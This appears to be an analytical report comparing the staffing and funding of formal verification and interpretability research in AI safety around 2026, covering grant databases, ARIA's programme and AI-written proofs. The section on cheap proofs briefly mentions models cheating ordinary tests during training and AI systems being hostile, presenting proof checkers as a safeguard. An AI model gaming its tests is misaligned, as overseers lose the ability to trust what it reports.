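The Beneficial AI Foundation, a nonprofit, works with Tegmark's group on AI that writes verified code. Tegmark's group also does interpretability research, so only part of it counts toward formal verification. Atlas Computing works on tools that help people write specifications. LawZero, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, hopes to estimate the probability that an action will cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high. This counts as formal verification only if the researchers can prove a bound on the estimate, so the range for LawZero starts at zero.

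Theorem is a start-up that uses AI to verify software. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who co-wrote its paper with Anthropic, earlier led *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They have moved from proving things about neural networks to proving things about ordinary software, much as ARIA did.

Adding these groups to ARIA's gives about 85 to 200 people inside the middle boundary at the end of 2026. ARIA's total already includes Abate's team, so anyone who adds university groups from a separate list would need to leave that team out to avoid counting it twice.

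### The profession outside AI safety

Many more people do formal verification for other reasons. Chip makers took it up widely after 1994, when a division error in Intel's Pentium processor cost the company $475 million. In aviation, a 2011 supplement to the main software standard lets manufacturers submit proofs in place of some tests. Security engineers verify cryptographic libraries, operating systems and the programs that control digital money.

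Security engineers could move into safety-motivated work most easily, because ARIA's cybersecurity teams need people to do the work these engineers already do. Some have started to move. Theorem and Anthropic's paper lists among its authors Dino Distefano, who helped create Infer, a tool that Facebook uses to find bugs, and Nickolai Zeldovich, an MIT professor known for a file system proven to survive crashes. Kathleen Fisher, who ran the American defence research programme that put verified software in a helicopter, is now ARIA's chief executive.

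Hardware and aviation engineers would need longer to adapt. They are used to components with fairly clear requirements, such as a circuit that has to divide correctly, and a language model has none. But they have experience turning what a customer wants into a precise specification, which is a rare and useful skill.

The researchers whose work is closest to AI safety are those who verify neural networks. They have an annual competition for their tools, and Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* reports that formal methods had already worked on some AI systems with more than 100 million parameters. Those systems are still tiny beside a large language model such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. Most of these researchers' proofs are also about robustness, from which we can infer little about what an AI agent might do with access to a company's computers. Some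 of them could work on certifying small neural controllers, for example in a power grid, and ARIA has funded several projects of that kind.

A newer group builds AI that proves theorems or writes verified code, at start-ups such as Harmonic and at the frontier labs. Safety researchers can use the resulting models without recruiting the people who build them. ARIA was counting on this when it cancelled its own machine learning call.

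### Neglected or only unconnected?

ARIA originally justified the programme, which Ammann now oversees, partly by arguing that the area was neglected. In an early description, it said very little research had gone into quantitative safety guarantees for AI. As evidence, Dalrymple reported that fewer than 0.4% of papers at top AI conferences mentioned mathematical proof or similar methods. He also counted about 3 papers on formal methods in AI in 2018 and about 30 in 2023, when the field as a whole published more than 5,000.

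Those numbers show that few AI researchers worked on proofs, but they don't measure how many people could. Verification specialists have their own conferences, which a search of AI conferences misses. A tenfold increase in five years (58% a year) also suggests that the two communities were already converging.

ARIA's first call is the best evidence that researchers will move into AI safety. With £3.5 million, less than Goodfire raised in its smallest funding round, it drew 22 projects from specialists in probability, programming languages and category theory (the study of how mathematical structures relate to each other). Hardly any of these specialists would have appeared in a 2023 count of AI safety researchers. This suggests that the field lacked money and well-defined problems more than it lacked qualified people.

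This changes what the $1/R$ rule implies for different people. Suppose a field has 30 people and a single grant could attract 30 more from outside it. A newcomer who joins because the headcount is low may find a year later that $R$ has doubled and that the new arrivals are better trained. Someone who persuades a funder to make the grant has added 30 people at once. A large pool of specialists in related fields therefore makes a field less attractive to a beginner and more attractive to a grantmaker, or to anyone who can explain safety problems to verification experts.

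The whole profession isn't necessarily available. Experienced engineers in industry are expensive, and many academics would take ARIA's money to continue what they were doing anyway. Seven of the 22 theory projects have already closed, and it's unclear whether their leaders will stay in AI safety. A grant can also attract people to the familiar parts of a problem, such as verifying a network protocol, rather than to unfamiliar ones, such as defining what it means for an AI agent not to manipulate its users.

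### Proofs have become cheap

Until recently, the main obstacle to formal verification was the labour of writing proofs. The standard example is the seL4 kernel. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that its 8,700 lines of C code took about 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work. That is more than two person-years for every thousand lines of code, which few organisations could fund.

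AI has removed much of that cost in about two years. A 2025 benchmark from the Beneficial AI Foundation and MIT tests "vericoding", which means writing verified code from a formal specification. It has 12,504 specifications in three programming languages, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each result. Models available at the time solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These rates can't be compared directly because the tasks differ between languages, and Dafny finds much of a proof automatically while Lean needs the steps spelled out. On a simpler Dafny task, proving that existing code is correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

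Those results are already old. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). At the seL4 team's pace of 10,000 lines per person-year, they would have taken 18,000 person-years to write. AI-written proofs are probably far longer than they need to be, and the properties were much simpler than seL4's. But even if people could have written proofs a hundredth as long, the work would have taken them 180 person-years, about as much as everyone in the safety-motivated field could do in a year.

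Smaller teams also benefit. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the firm Trail of Bits reviewed the security of Miden, a new virtual machine (a program that imitates a computer). Over six months, the firm's AI agents built analysis tools and a Lean model of the machine. The work produced 95 machine-checked proofs about Miden's core library, and the tools found a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' money.

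Mathematics has changed even faster. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can even slightly improve on the standard approximations for many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes that the conjecture's proof came with a certificate that Lean can check, and that almost nobody had understood any of the 372 proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, compared the text to something written on psychedelics. Six weeks later, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

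People can rely on a proof they don't understand, which is good for safety. Even if the AI system that wrote the proof is unreliable or hostile, the checker is a small program that accepts only valid steps. Dalrymple adds that a proof checker is harder for a model to cheat in training than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. He hopes the frontier labs will use ARIA's open-source tools to train their models. If they do, the people who build those tools will also reduce the number of people needed to write proofs.

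### What remains for people to do

A checked proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state in Lean. Mathematicians have agreed for more than a century on what it means, so they can check those lines and ignore the other 17.4 million. Nobody has a comparable statement for "this AI system won't help anyone build a biological weapon".

Anthropic and Theorem avoided this difficulty in their work on 123 libraries by choosing a property that applies to almost any program. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested the libraries by feeding them huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem replaced those tests with proofs that the programs exit normally on all permitted inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry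 points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Nobody had to write down what each library is for, so an image decoder could turn every photograph upside down and still satisfy the specification.

ARIA (2026), in its cybersecurity call, describes formal methods as proof that a system's behaviour "is confined to its specification". Anything the specification permits by mistake can therefore still happen. Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, thinks this limit is permanent, because specifications never fully state what people want. He also points out that modern programs depend on systems run by other organisations that don't share their code, so any model of the whole has to simplify. A proof that rules out most attacks is still worth having, but a better theorem prover wouldn't do the work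 of specifying what people want or modelling those outside systems.

Guaranteed safe AI needs specifications about the outside world, which are harder still. One specification Ammann proposes would cap the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. Someone has to decide what counts as harm, over what period, and how much extra risk is acceptable to the people who would bear it. ARIA also funds work on this, including Markus Brill's project at the University of Warwick on combining different people's safety preferences into one specification.

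A world model then has to supply the probabilities. Giacobbe's theory project is about supermartingale certificates, a type of proof that shows clearly what the model contributes. The aim is to find a function $V$ that gives each state $x$ of the system a danger score of zero or more, and whose average never rises from one step to the next:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t\right] \le V(x_t).$$

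If every unsafe state has a score of at least $\lambda$, the probability that the system ever reaches one is at most $V(x_0)/\lambda$, where $x_0$ is the starting state. For example, if a power grid starts with a score of 1 and its unsafe states all score at least 1,000, it has at most a 0.1% chance of ever becoming unsafe. Finding $V$ is difficult, but AI can do it by training a neural network, and checking the result is much easier. However, the average on the left comes from the world model. If the model leaves out storms, the 0.1% bound doesn't account for them, and the proof checker won't detect the omission.

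AI can also help with world models and specifications. Trail of Bits' agents, for example, wrote the Lean model of Miden. That was a favourable case, because Miden is a computer program whose code the agents could read. For a hospital or a supply chain, much of the information is in people's heads. A team from the start-up HASH, one of ARIA's first-round application projects, interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry while building its models of how drugs get to patients.

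Someone also has to check what the AI writes. Ammann expects that as proofs get larger, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and part of ARIA's programme aims to help a small human team review them. Many of the best reviewers will be epidemiologists, grid engineers and others who have never written a formal proof. A headcount of verification researchers leaves them out, yet guaranteed safe AI may be shorter on their time than on proof engineers' time.

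## Measuring each field's share of grants

Many grantmakers publish a database that gives each grant's recipient, amount and purpose. Anyone can download one, sort the grants by agenda and calculate the share of money that went to interpretability or formal verification. Thomas Barnes did this in a few hours for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024).

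Barnes took the grants in the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", excluded the policy grants and assigned each of the rest to a research area. He usually relied on the grant's title alone, and he warns that the result contains errors. By his count, technical AI safety had received $28 million in 2024 by October. Evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of that, or about $19 million. The other $9 million went to interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting, field-building and some smaller areas.

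### Interpretability's share in 2024

Barnes's summary doesn't give interpretability its own percentage, but grant titles allow a rough estimate. Three grants from 2024 have the word in their titles. The largest, Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research (2024)*, gave David Bau's group $1,095,017. The other two appear on sites that keep their own copies of the records. Longterm Wiki's *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* gives $1,000,000, awarded in January. Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* (2024) gives $737,000, awarded in September. (Good Ventures is the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's money.)

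Together these come to $2.83 million, or 10% of the $28 million. Barnes's data may give a lower figure, because Open Philanthropy might not have posted the later grants on its website by October. With only the Harvard grant, the share would be 4%.

An Open Philanthropy grantmaker who replied to the post agreed with most of it but added some corrections. The website didn't yet show every grant Open Philanthropy had approved, so $28 million was a modest underestimate and not directly comparable with earlier years. Many of the evaluation grants had also come from a single call for proposals, which lowered interpretability's share without reducing its funding. The three interpretability grants make up almost a third of the money that went to everything except evaluations, so interpretability would have looked much better supported if that call had been smaller.

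The choice of total affects the share just as much. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025) estimates that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. Open Philanthropy's own figure for technical safety that year was about $50 million. The same $2.83 million is 24% of the first total and 6% of the second.

Barnes also reported that funding for everything except evaluations fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The projection appears to be the $9 million found by October, scaled up from ten months to twelve. That accounts for the rest of the year but not for approved grants that were missing from the website, so the true fall was probably smaller than the 83% he calculated.

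Even a real fall could have causes other than the funder losing interest. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in a forum comment that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its spending. He added that when Open Philanthropy looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. If grantmakers are scarce, good projects go without money and a new donor could do a lot of good, whereas a shortage of good projects means the field needs people who can design them.

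### From a list of grants to a share

Barnes's method is a reasonable start, and most of its errors can be fixed. Anyone repeating it should save a dated copy of the database, because funders revise old entries. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) originally listed $116,072 for a postdoctoral researcher. Good Ventures' *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) was updated in September 2025 and now lists $72,062 for the same grant.

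Filtering grants by focus area misses some relevant ones. A commenter on Barnes's post pointed out that Open Philanthropy also funds a lot of technical field-building through a separate programme, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. For example, Longterm Wiki's *Sincxpress Education — Mechanistic Interpretability Course Development* lists a grant for an online course on reverse-engineering neural networks under that programme. It's safer to search the descriptions of all grants and then remove the irrelevant ones by hand.

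General support grants are hard to classify because their titles give little information about the research they fund. Open Philanthropy made two grants totalling $1,557,000 to Timaeus for "operating expenses". Timaeus's research falls within the middle boundary for interpretability, but the title doesn't show that. A sensible rule is to divide general support between fields in the same proportions as the recipient's research staff. All the Timaeus money would then count towards interpretability, as would a fifth of a general grant to Transluce if three of its 15 staff work on interpretability.

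Some grant descriptions list several purposes. Open Philanthropy gave the training programme MATS $660,000 for projects by a group of scholars, and described the programme as covering alignment, interpretability and governance. An equal split would assign $220,000 to interpretability, though the number of scholars in each subject would be a better guide. The Harvard grant's title also names three purposes, but the whole $1 million counts as interpretability because all the work is research on a network's internals. According to Open Philanthropy, the researchers would study whether language models have developed internal models of their users and of themselves.

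The hardest entry is an April 2022 award that Open Philanthropy divided among researchers. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) gives the total as $16,604,737 and lists 24 recipients, six of them under interpretability, but doesn't give individual amounts. If all 24 received equal amounts, interpretability got about $4.2 million. The title doesn't mention interpretability, so classifying grants by title would count none of this money toward it. Open Philanthropy originally gave the total as $14,459,002.

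The word "interpretability" in a description doesn't determine whether a grant counts either. Open Philanthropy gave Leap Labs $230,000 for interpretability research, "particularly model agnostic interpretability". Researchers using model-agnostic methods often study only how a network's outputs change with its inputs. Such work fails the method test, so someone would have to check what Leap Labs did before counting the grant.

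After labeling the grants, an analyst should divide each one across the years it funds. Four of the larger interpretability grants, to EleutherAI, Northeastern, Harvard and the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, total $5.5 million. One lasts four years and the others two, so together they provide about $2.1 million a year when all four are running. Counting each grant in full in the year it was awarded would make spending appear to jump and then collapse, even though the researchers' budgets stayed fairly steady.

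Unpublished grants can only be estimated. Some are published late, and downloading the data again a year later shows how much the older totals have grown. If the 2024 total rose by a quarter between downloads, the first published total for 2025 probably needs raising by about a quarter too. Other grants are never published, and the best check on those is the funder's own total. Suppose Open Philanthropy's $50 million for 2024 covers the same kinds of work as Barnes's $28 million. Interpretability's share could then be anywhere from 6%, if none of the missing $22 million went to interpretability, to 50%, if all of it did. If the missing grants resemble the published ones, the share is 10%, but anyone who reports that figure should state the assumption.

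### Totals for 2025 and 2026

Grant amounts are much larger now than when Barnes did his analysis. A mid-2026 digest of AI safety funders estimates that Coefficient Giving made $400 million in public grants in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026. Several other funders are also growing quickly.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
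| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Smaller funders | $29 million | $50 million |
| **Sum** | **$554 million** | **$1.78 billion** |

These figures are best guesses. The digest's author got Longview's figure for 2026 by doubling what it had moved by June. The last row leaves out two small funders that have no forecast. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

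The figures for Coefficient Giving's grants in 2024 ($28 million) and 2025 ($400 million) aren't comparable. Barnes's $28 million counts technical safety grants from one focus area over ten months, while the $400 million covers a full year of grants from two funds and includes policy work. The figures therefore don't show that technical safety grants grew fourteenfold, and applying Barnes's 10% share for interpretability to the $400 million doesn't give a usable estimate of interpretability funding.

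No published analysis appears to divide the 2025 grants by agenda. At five minutes each, one person could read all 226 grant descriptions in about 19 hours. Starting with the largest makes sense because a few grants can make up most of a year's funding. In 2017, one $30 million grant to OpenAI accounted for 69% of what Open Philanthropy gave to technical safety.

### The 2025 call and the Alignment Project

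Calls for proposals show what a funder wants to support, which is weaker evidence than what it ends up funding. In early 2025, the announcement *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* offered $40 million for technical research. The guide for applicants, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, describes 21 research areas. Five clearly belong to interpretability:

- applications of white-box techniques, meaning methods that use a model's internals
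- activation monitoring
- finding feature representations
- toy models for interpretability
- interpretability benchmarks

Two more areas, transparent architectures and estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals, probably belong to interpretability too. If all 21 areas received equal funding, the five to seven interpretability areas would receive $9.5 million to $13.3 million in total. But Open Philanthropy starred its seven favourite areas, and only one of them, applications of white-box techniques, belongs to interpretability. It also set a high bar for three areas, including transparent architectures. If the starred areas had split all the money equally, interpretability would have received $5.7 million.

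Even these areas overlap. The starred area on alternatives to adversarial training includes methods that search a model's activations for states that trigger bad behaviour, and some projects using these methods would count as interpretability. Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published how the awards were divided among the 21 areas, so interpretability's share remains unknown. None of the areas is formal verification, so researchers in that field would have had to present their work as something else or apply elsewhere.

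The UK's AI Security Institute leads an international fund called the Alignment Project. *UK AISI's Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60. With £27 million for 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000.

But official descriptions of the £27 million differ. The February 2026 government announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* says the fund will make that amount available and that a second round will follow. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says the first round alone awarded more than £27 million, and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. If the £27 million was originally meant to cover both rounds, the first 60 projects may have received less than £450,000 each on average.

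Interpretability is one of 11 research priorities in My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, alongside subjects such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. If the funding were divided equally, interpretability would get about £2.5 million. That figure would be weak evidence of how funders in general see interpretability, because the organisers deliberately focused on areas they thought the AI safety community underrated, according to *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*.

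Grants are easy to misclassify by keyword or recipient. UK AISI describes a LawZero project with a "prover-verifier" design, in which one part of an AI system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language, so the checking isn't formal verification unless someone also proves that it meets a specification. Surya Ganguli of Stanford co-leads another project, on making training more predictable. Good Ventures lists Ganguli under interpretability in the 2022 award, but this project concerns the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters during training, so labeling it by recipient would wrongly count it as interpretability.

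Canada's contribution is small enough to classify by hand. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four projects that each receive C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. They cover game-theoretic guarantees for groups of AI agents, the statistics of corrective training, simulated physics data for studying how models learn, and the risk of rare failures. None is clearly interpretability, although the programme's directors say the projects will help make AI systems "interpretable". The game theory project could count as formal verification if the researchers prove that a specified system behaves safely, rather than proving a theorem about idealised agents. If so, verification gets a quarter of Canada's C$660,000 for the first year and interpretability gets nothing. Four projects out of 60 are too few to infer much about the rest.

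### Are interpretability papers 37 times ahead of the money?

A history of AI safety published in July 2026 covers 323 dated events, including 79 grants, and compares each agenda's grant money with its number of preprints. Interpretability had about 37 times as many preprints as one would expect from its grant money, the largest excess of any agenda.

The calculation starts with the average number of papers per dollar across agendas, $\bar a$. For an agenda with $P$ papers and $M$ dollars in grants, the gap is

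$$\frac{P}{\bar a \times M}.$$

For interpretability, $M$ is $1.04 million. The author counted 34 papers in 2020, 69 in 2021, 81 in 2022, 125 in 2023, 257 in 2024 and 657 in 2025, for a total of 1,223. If those are the papers in the comparison, the average agenda produced about 32 papers per million dollars. At that rate, interpretability's grants would have produced about 33 papers, and 1,223 is 37 times that.

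The numerator is a reasonable rough measure of activity. The author first searched for "interpretability", found that it brought in almost all of general machine learning, and switched to narrower terms such as "mechanistic interpretability" and "sparse autoencoders", which cut the count severalfold. With the first search, the headline figure could easily have been "over 100 times".

The denominator is much worse. Open Philanthropy made interpretability grants of $562,128 to Northeastern, $737,000 to the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group and $230,000 to Leap Labs. These three grants add up to $1.53 million, already 50% more than the total in the history. If we exclude Leap Labs because of the doubt about its methods, the sum is still $1.3 million. A longer search finds many more such grants.

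| Recipient | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | $2,642,273 | Open Philanthropy |
| Northeastern University (2024) | $1,095,017 | Open Philanthropy |
| Harvard University | $1,000,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford University | $743,500 | Longterm Wiki |
| Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group | $737,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Northeastern University (2022) | $562,128 | Open Philanthropy |
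| Leap Labs | $230,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR.AI | $100,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| Northeastern University (2023) | $72,062 | Good Ventures |
| Neel Nanda | $70,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR.AI | $50,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| **Sum** | **$7,301,980** | |

The EleutherAI grant alone is 2.5 times the $1.04 million. Adding the Timaeus grants and a quarter of the 2022 award brings the total to about $13 million, all from one funder.

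The gap shrinks in proportion as the money grows.

| Money counted for interpretability | Amount | Papers compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Figure in the history | $1.04 million | 37 times |
| Three Open Philanthropy grants | $1.53 million | 25 times |
| All grants in the table above | $7.3 million | 5 times |
| The same, with Timaeus and part of the 2022 award | $13 million | 3 times |

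This comparison is a little unfair to the history, because a harder search would find missing grants for other agendas too, which would lower the average number of papers per dollar and widen interpretability's gap. The dataset has $177 million in individual grants from Open Philanthropy, while the funder's annual totals come to about $305 million, or 1.7 times as much. If the dataset understates funding for every other agenda by the same factor, interpretability's gap is about fivefold rather than threefold. It's hard to get back to a 37-fold gap without assuming that the other agendas are missing grants on the same scale as interpretability.

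A remaining gap of three to five doesn't show that funders neglect interpretability, because the papers and the grants cover different groups of people. The paper search includes work by company researchers and by academics with no interest in AI risk, while the grants come only from safety funders. The author records venture capital separately from the grants, and nobody outside the labs knows their interpretability budgets. Including Goodfire's $50 million round from 2025 would raise interpretability's funding to $63 million and put its paper count below the prediction, but a fair comparison would also have to include investment in every other agenda.

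The history labels whole institutes, which has the same weakness as McAleese's labels for whole labs. It records $96.7 million in grants for evaluations, but $66 million of that is for the Canadian and Australian safety institutes and the EU AI Office. Of the four Canadian projects Brooks describes, only the one on rare failures is mainly about evaluation. The author acknowledges many of these limits and warns that both money and papers are proxies, though the "37 times" figure is much easier to remember than that warning.

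### Why formal verification looks better funded

The same dataset records $74 million from ARIA, the UK agency whose £59 million programme supports much of the safety-motivated work on formal verification. Verification therefore seems to get 71 times as much grant money as interpretability, which gets $1.04 million.

Much of this difference comes from how the two amounts entered the dataset. A government programme usually announces its whole budget at once, so a single entry captures it. Interpretability grants are spread over many recipients and years, and anyone who doesn't search for each one will miss most of them. Counting the $13 million from Open Philanthropy lowers the ratio from 71 to less than 6. The history converts £59 million to $74 million, while Transformer converts it to $79 million. This $5 million difference in exchange rates is almost five times the amount the history records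 for interpretability.

Not all of ARIA's money goes to verification, either. The projects listed with Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* include one by Timaeus and another comparing how neural networks and people learn. Arb Research classifies both kinds of work as interpretability. Other projects on the list concern learning theory, which may never lead to a proof about a particular system. Counting all of ARIA's spending as verification therefore overstates funding for verification and understates funding for interpretability.

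After these corrections, verification probably still receives more in grants than interpretability. ARIA's budget averages about £17 million a year, or $21 million at the exchange rate used in the history. The interpretability grants identified here come to perhaps $3 million to $5 million a year, though a complete search that included the larger budgets of 2025 and 2026 could raise that considerably.

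But most of interpretability's funding doesn't appear in grants databases. Frontier labs spend an estimated $20 million to $85 million a year on salaries and overheads for their own interpretability teams, and investors fund start-ups such as Goodfire. Even the low end of the labs' spending would be enough to close the gap with ARIA. Safety-motivated verification also gets some company money, for example at Theorem, but it depends much more on public and charitable funding, so grants databases cover a much larger share of its income.

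Grants and company spending can affect each other. A grantmaker who sees companies hiring interpretability researchers may reasonably decide to fund something else. Interpretability's share of grants would then fall because the field is well funded, and someone who looked only at grants would call it neglected.

Grant totals are still useful to people who depend on grants. A professor who wants to study language models at a university can't apply for Google DeepMind's internal budget, and an investment in Goodfire won't pay for doctoral students. The few million dollars a year in identifiable interpretability grants is closer to the funding that professor could seek than the much larger sum companies spend.

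## Combining people, money and AI labour into one estimate

Headcounts, funding rounds, multi-year programmes and single grants need a common unit before we can add or compare them. The obvious units are dollars a year and FTEs, and every conversion needs an assumption that can change the answer. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations here estimate the position at the end of 2026 and use the middle boundary for both fields, which includes all safety-motivated work that uses the relevant methods.

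### From committed sums to annual flows

Dividing a committed sum by the number of years it will last gives an annual flow. Goodfire hasn't announced how long its $150 million third round should last. Over two years it comes to $75 million a year, and over three years to $50 million.

If Goodfire has about 100 people, spending $75 million or $50 million a year works out to $750,000 or $500,000 per person, which fits the $0.5 million to $1 million estimated for a frontier lab. Spending the whole $150 million round in one year would mean spending $1.5 million per person, which seems too much. The gap between funding rounds is a poor guide to how long the money will last, because start-ups usually raise more well before they run out. Goodfire raised its third round ten months after its second, and spreading the $150 million over ten months would give a rate of $180 million a year.

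Counting half of Goodfire's spending, as for its staff, leaves $25 million to $38 million a year for interpretability at the middle boundary.

ARIA's programme has a stated duration, so estimating its annual funding takes less guesswork. Its £59 million, spread over the three and a half years to the end of 2027, averages £16.9 million a year. That is $22.6 million at Transformer's 2025 exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound, or $21.1 million at the $1.25 implied by the July 2026 history of AI safety. Either rate is acceptable, but comparisons across several years should use one dated rate throughout so that currency movements aren't mistaken for budget changes.

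An average can still be wrong for a particular year. In May 2026, according to Ammann, ARIA had committed all the money for tools but had not yet allocated all the money for applications. If 60% of the budget is spent in the programme's last 18 months, ARIA would be spending £23.6 million a year, or about $32 million, at the end of 2026.

The next table adds the other flows. For the labs, we assume 50 to 110 interpretability staff at $0.5 million to $1 million each. For other verification groups, we assume 13 to 49 people at £150,000 to £250,000 each, the same cost per person as for ARIA's teams.

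| Spending in $ million a year | Low | High | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability at three frontier labs | 25 | 110 | 52 |
| Half of Goodfire | 25 | 38 | 31 |
| Identified interpretability grants | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| **Interpretability total** | **53** | **153** | **87** |
| ARIA's programme | 23 | 32 | 27 |
| Other verification groups | 3 | 16 | 7 |
| **Formal verification total** | **26** | **48** | **34** |

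The midpoint in each total row is the sum of the midpoints above it. Interpretability's total is 2.6 times verification's. The true ratio may be a little higher, since the verification total includes some ARIA projects that aren't verification.

### What a researcher costs

Headcounts give a larger ratio. Arb Research's range of 384 to 934 FTEs for interpretability dates from late 2025. A year's growth at 21 to 26% raises it to about 465 to 1,180, with a geometric midpoint of 740. Verification has an estimated 85 to 200 people, with a geometric midpoint of 130, so interpretability is about 5.7 times as large. This is lower than the earlier ratio of 19 because the verification count now includes everyone working towards proofs for safety reasons, not only those working on guaranteed safe AI.

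Multiplying both headcounts by the same cost per researcher leaves the ratio at 5.7. The conversion matters only if researchers in one field cost more on average. Suppose a share $s$ of interpretability researchers work at companies and cost $h$ each, while everyone else in both fields costs $l$. Then

$$\frac{\text{cost of interpretability}}{\text{cost of verification}} = \frac{N_I}{N_V}\left[1 + s\left(\frac{h}{l}-1\right)\right],$$

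where $N_I$ and $N_V$ are the two headcounts. The three frontier labs and half of Goodfire have about 125 interpretability staff between them, so $s$ is about one in six.

The low cost is $100,000 a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that a postdoctoral researcher in AI earns around $50,000, and benefits, equipment and buildings might double what the employer pays. The high cost is $750,000, the middle of the range implied by Arb Research's figures for Google DeepMind's spending and staff.

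| Assumed cost per researcher | Interpretability ÷ verification |
|---|---|
| The same for everyone | 5.7 |
| $750,000 at companies, $250,000 elsewhere | 7.6 |
| $750,000 at companies, $100,000 elsewhere | 11.8 |
| $750,000 for all interpretability, $100,000 for all verification | 43 |

The estimate of 43 is wrong because it uses the cost of a Google DeepMind employee for every doctoral student who studies sparse coding. The estimate of 11.8 is probably also too high. At $100,000 each, all 130 verification researchers would cost $13 million a year, which is less than ARIA alone spends. The estimate of 7.6 is the most believable of the four, because people who build secure software cost more than postdocs.

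At those rates, interpretability as a whole would cost about $248 million a year, almost three times the $87 million in the table of flows. Most of the difference would be the cost of employing some 600 people outside the labs and Goodfire. Many are presumably academics, whose salaries come from university budgets and general science grants that no list of AI safety funding includes. Arb Research may also have counted some people more than once.

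Spending is also an imperfect measure of effort. Epoch AI estimates that the best-paid AI researchers earn more than $30 million a year. If a lab moved one of them to interpretability, the field's identified spending would rise by a third, though it would have gained only one researcher. That salary would also exceed ARIA's average annual budget for its whole programme. Such a researcher may well be worth many ordinary ones, but pay reflects what companies will bid for someone, which depends on much more than how many safety problems that person would solve.

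### AI labour

Researchers now hand much of their work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing and testing code. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of AI in October at $2,400 a day, at the prices it charges customers. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 a year, roughly as much as the researcher costs. A headcount leaves out the agents' work, so it understates the effort at a lab that can afford them.

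How much AI speeds up research is much less clear. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in July that AI had probably begun to speed up AI research but that the size of the effect was hard to determine. Later figures vary widely. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day. Taken literally, that figure means each researcher has almost six assistants. But the agents finished only 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement.

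OpenAI surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Someone who would make that trade presumably thinks that 60 people with agents can match 100 without them, which would multiply each person's work by about 1.7. METR got a similar number by a different method. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. This is one company's rate of progress, so it's only a rough stand-in for a labour multiplier.

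Epoch AI had language models estimate how long the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the contributors would have built less or built something different.

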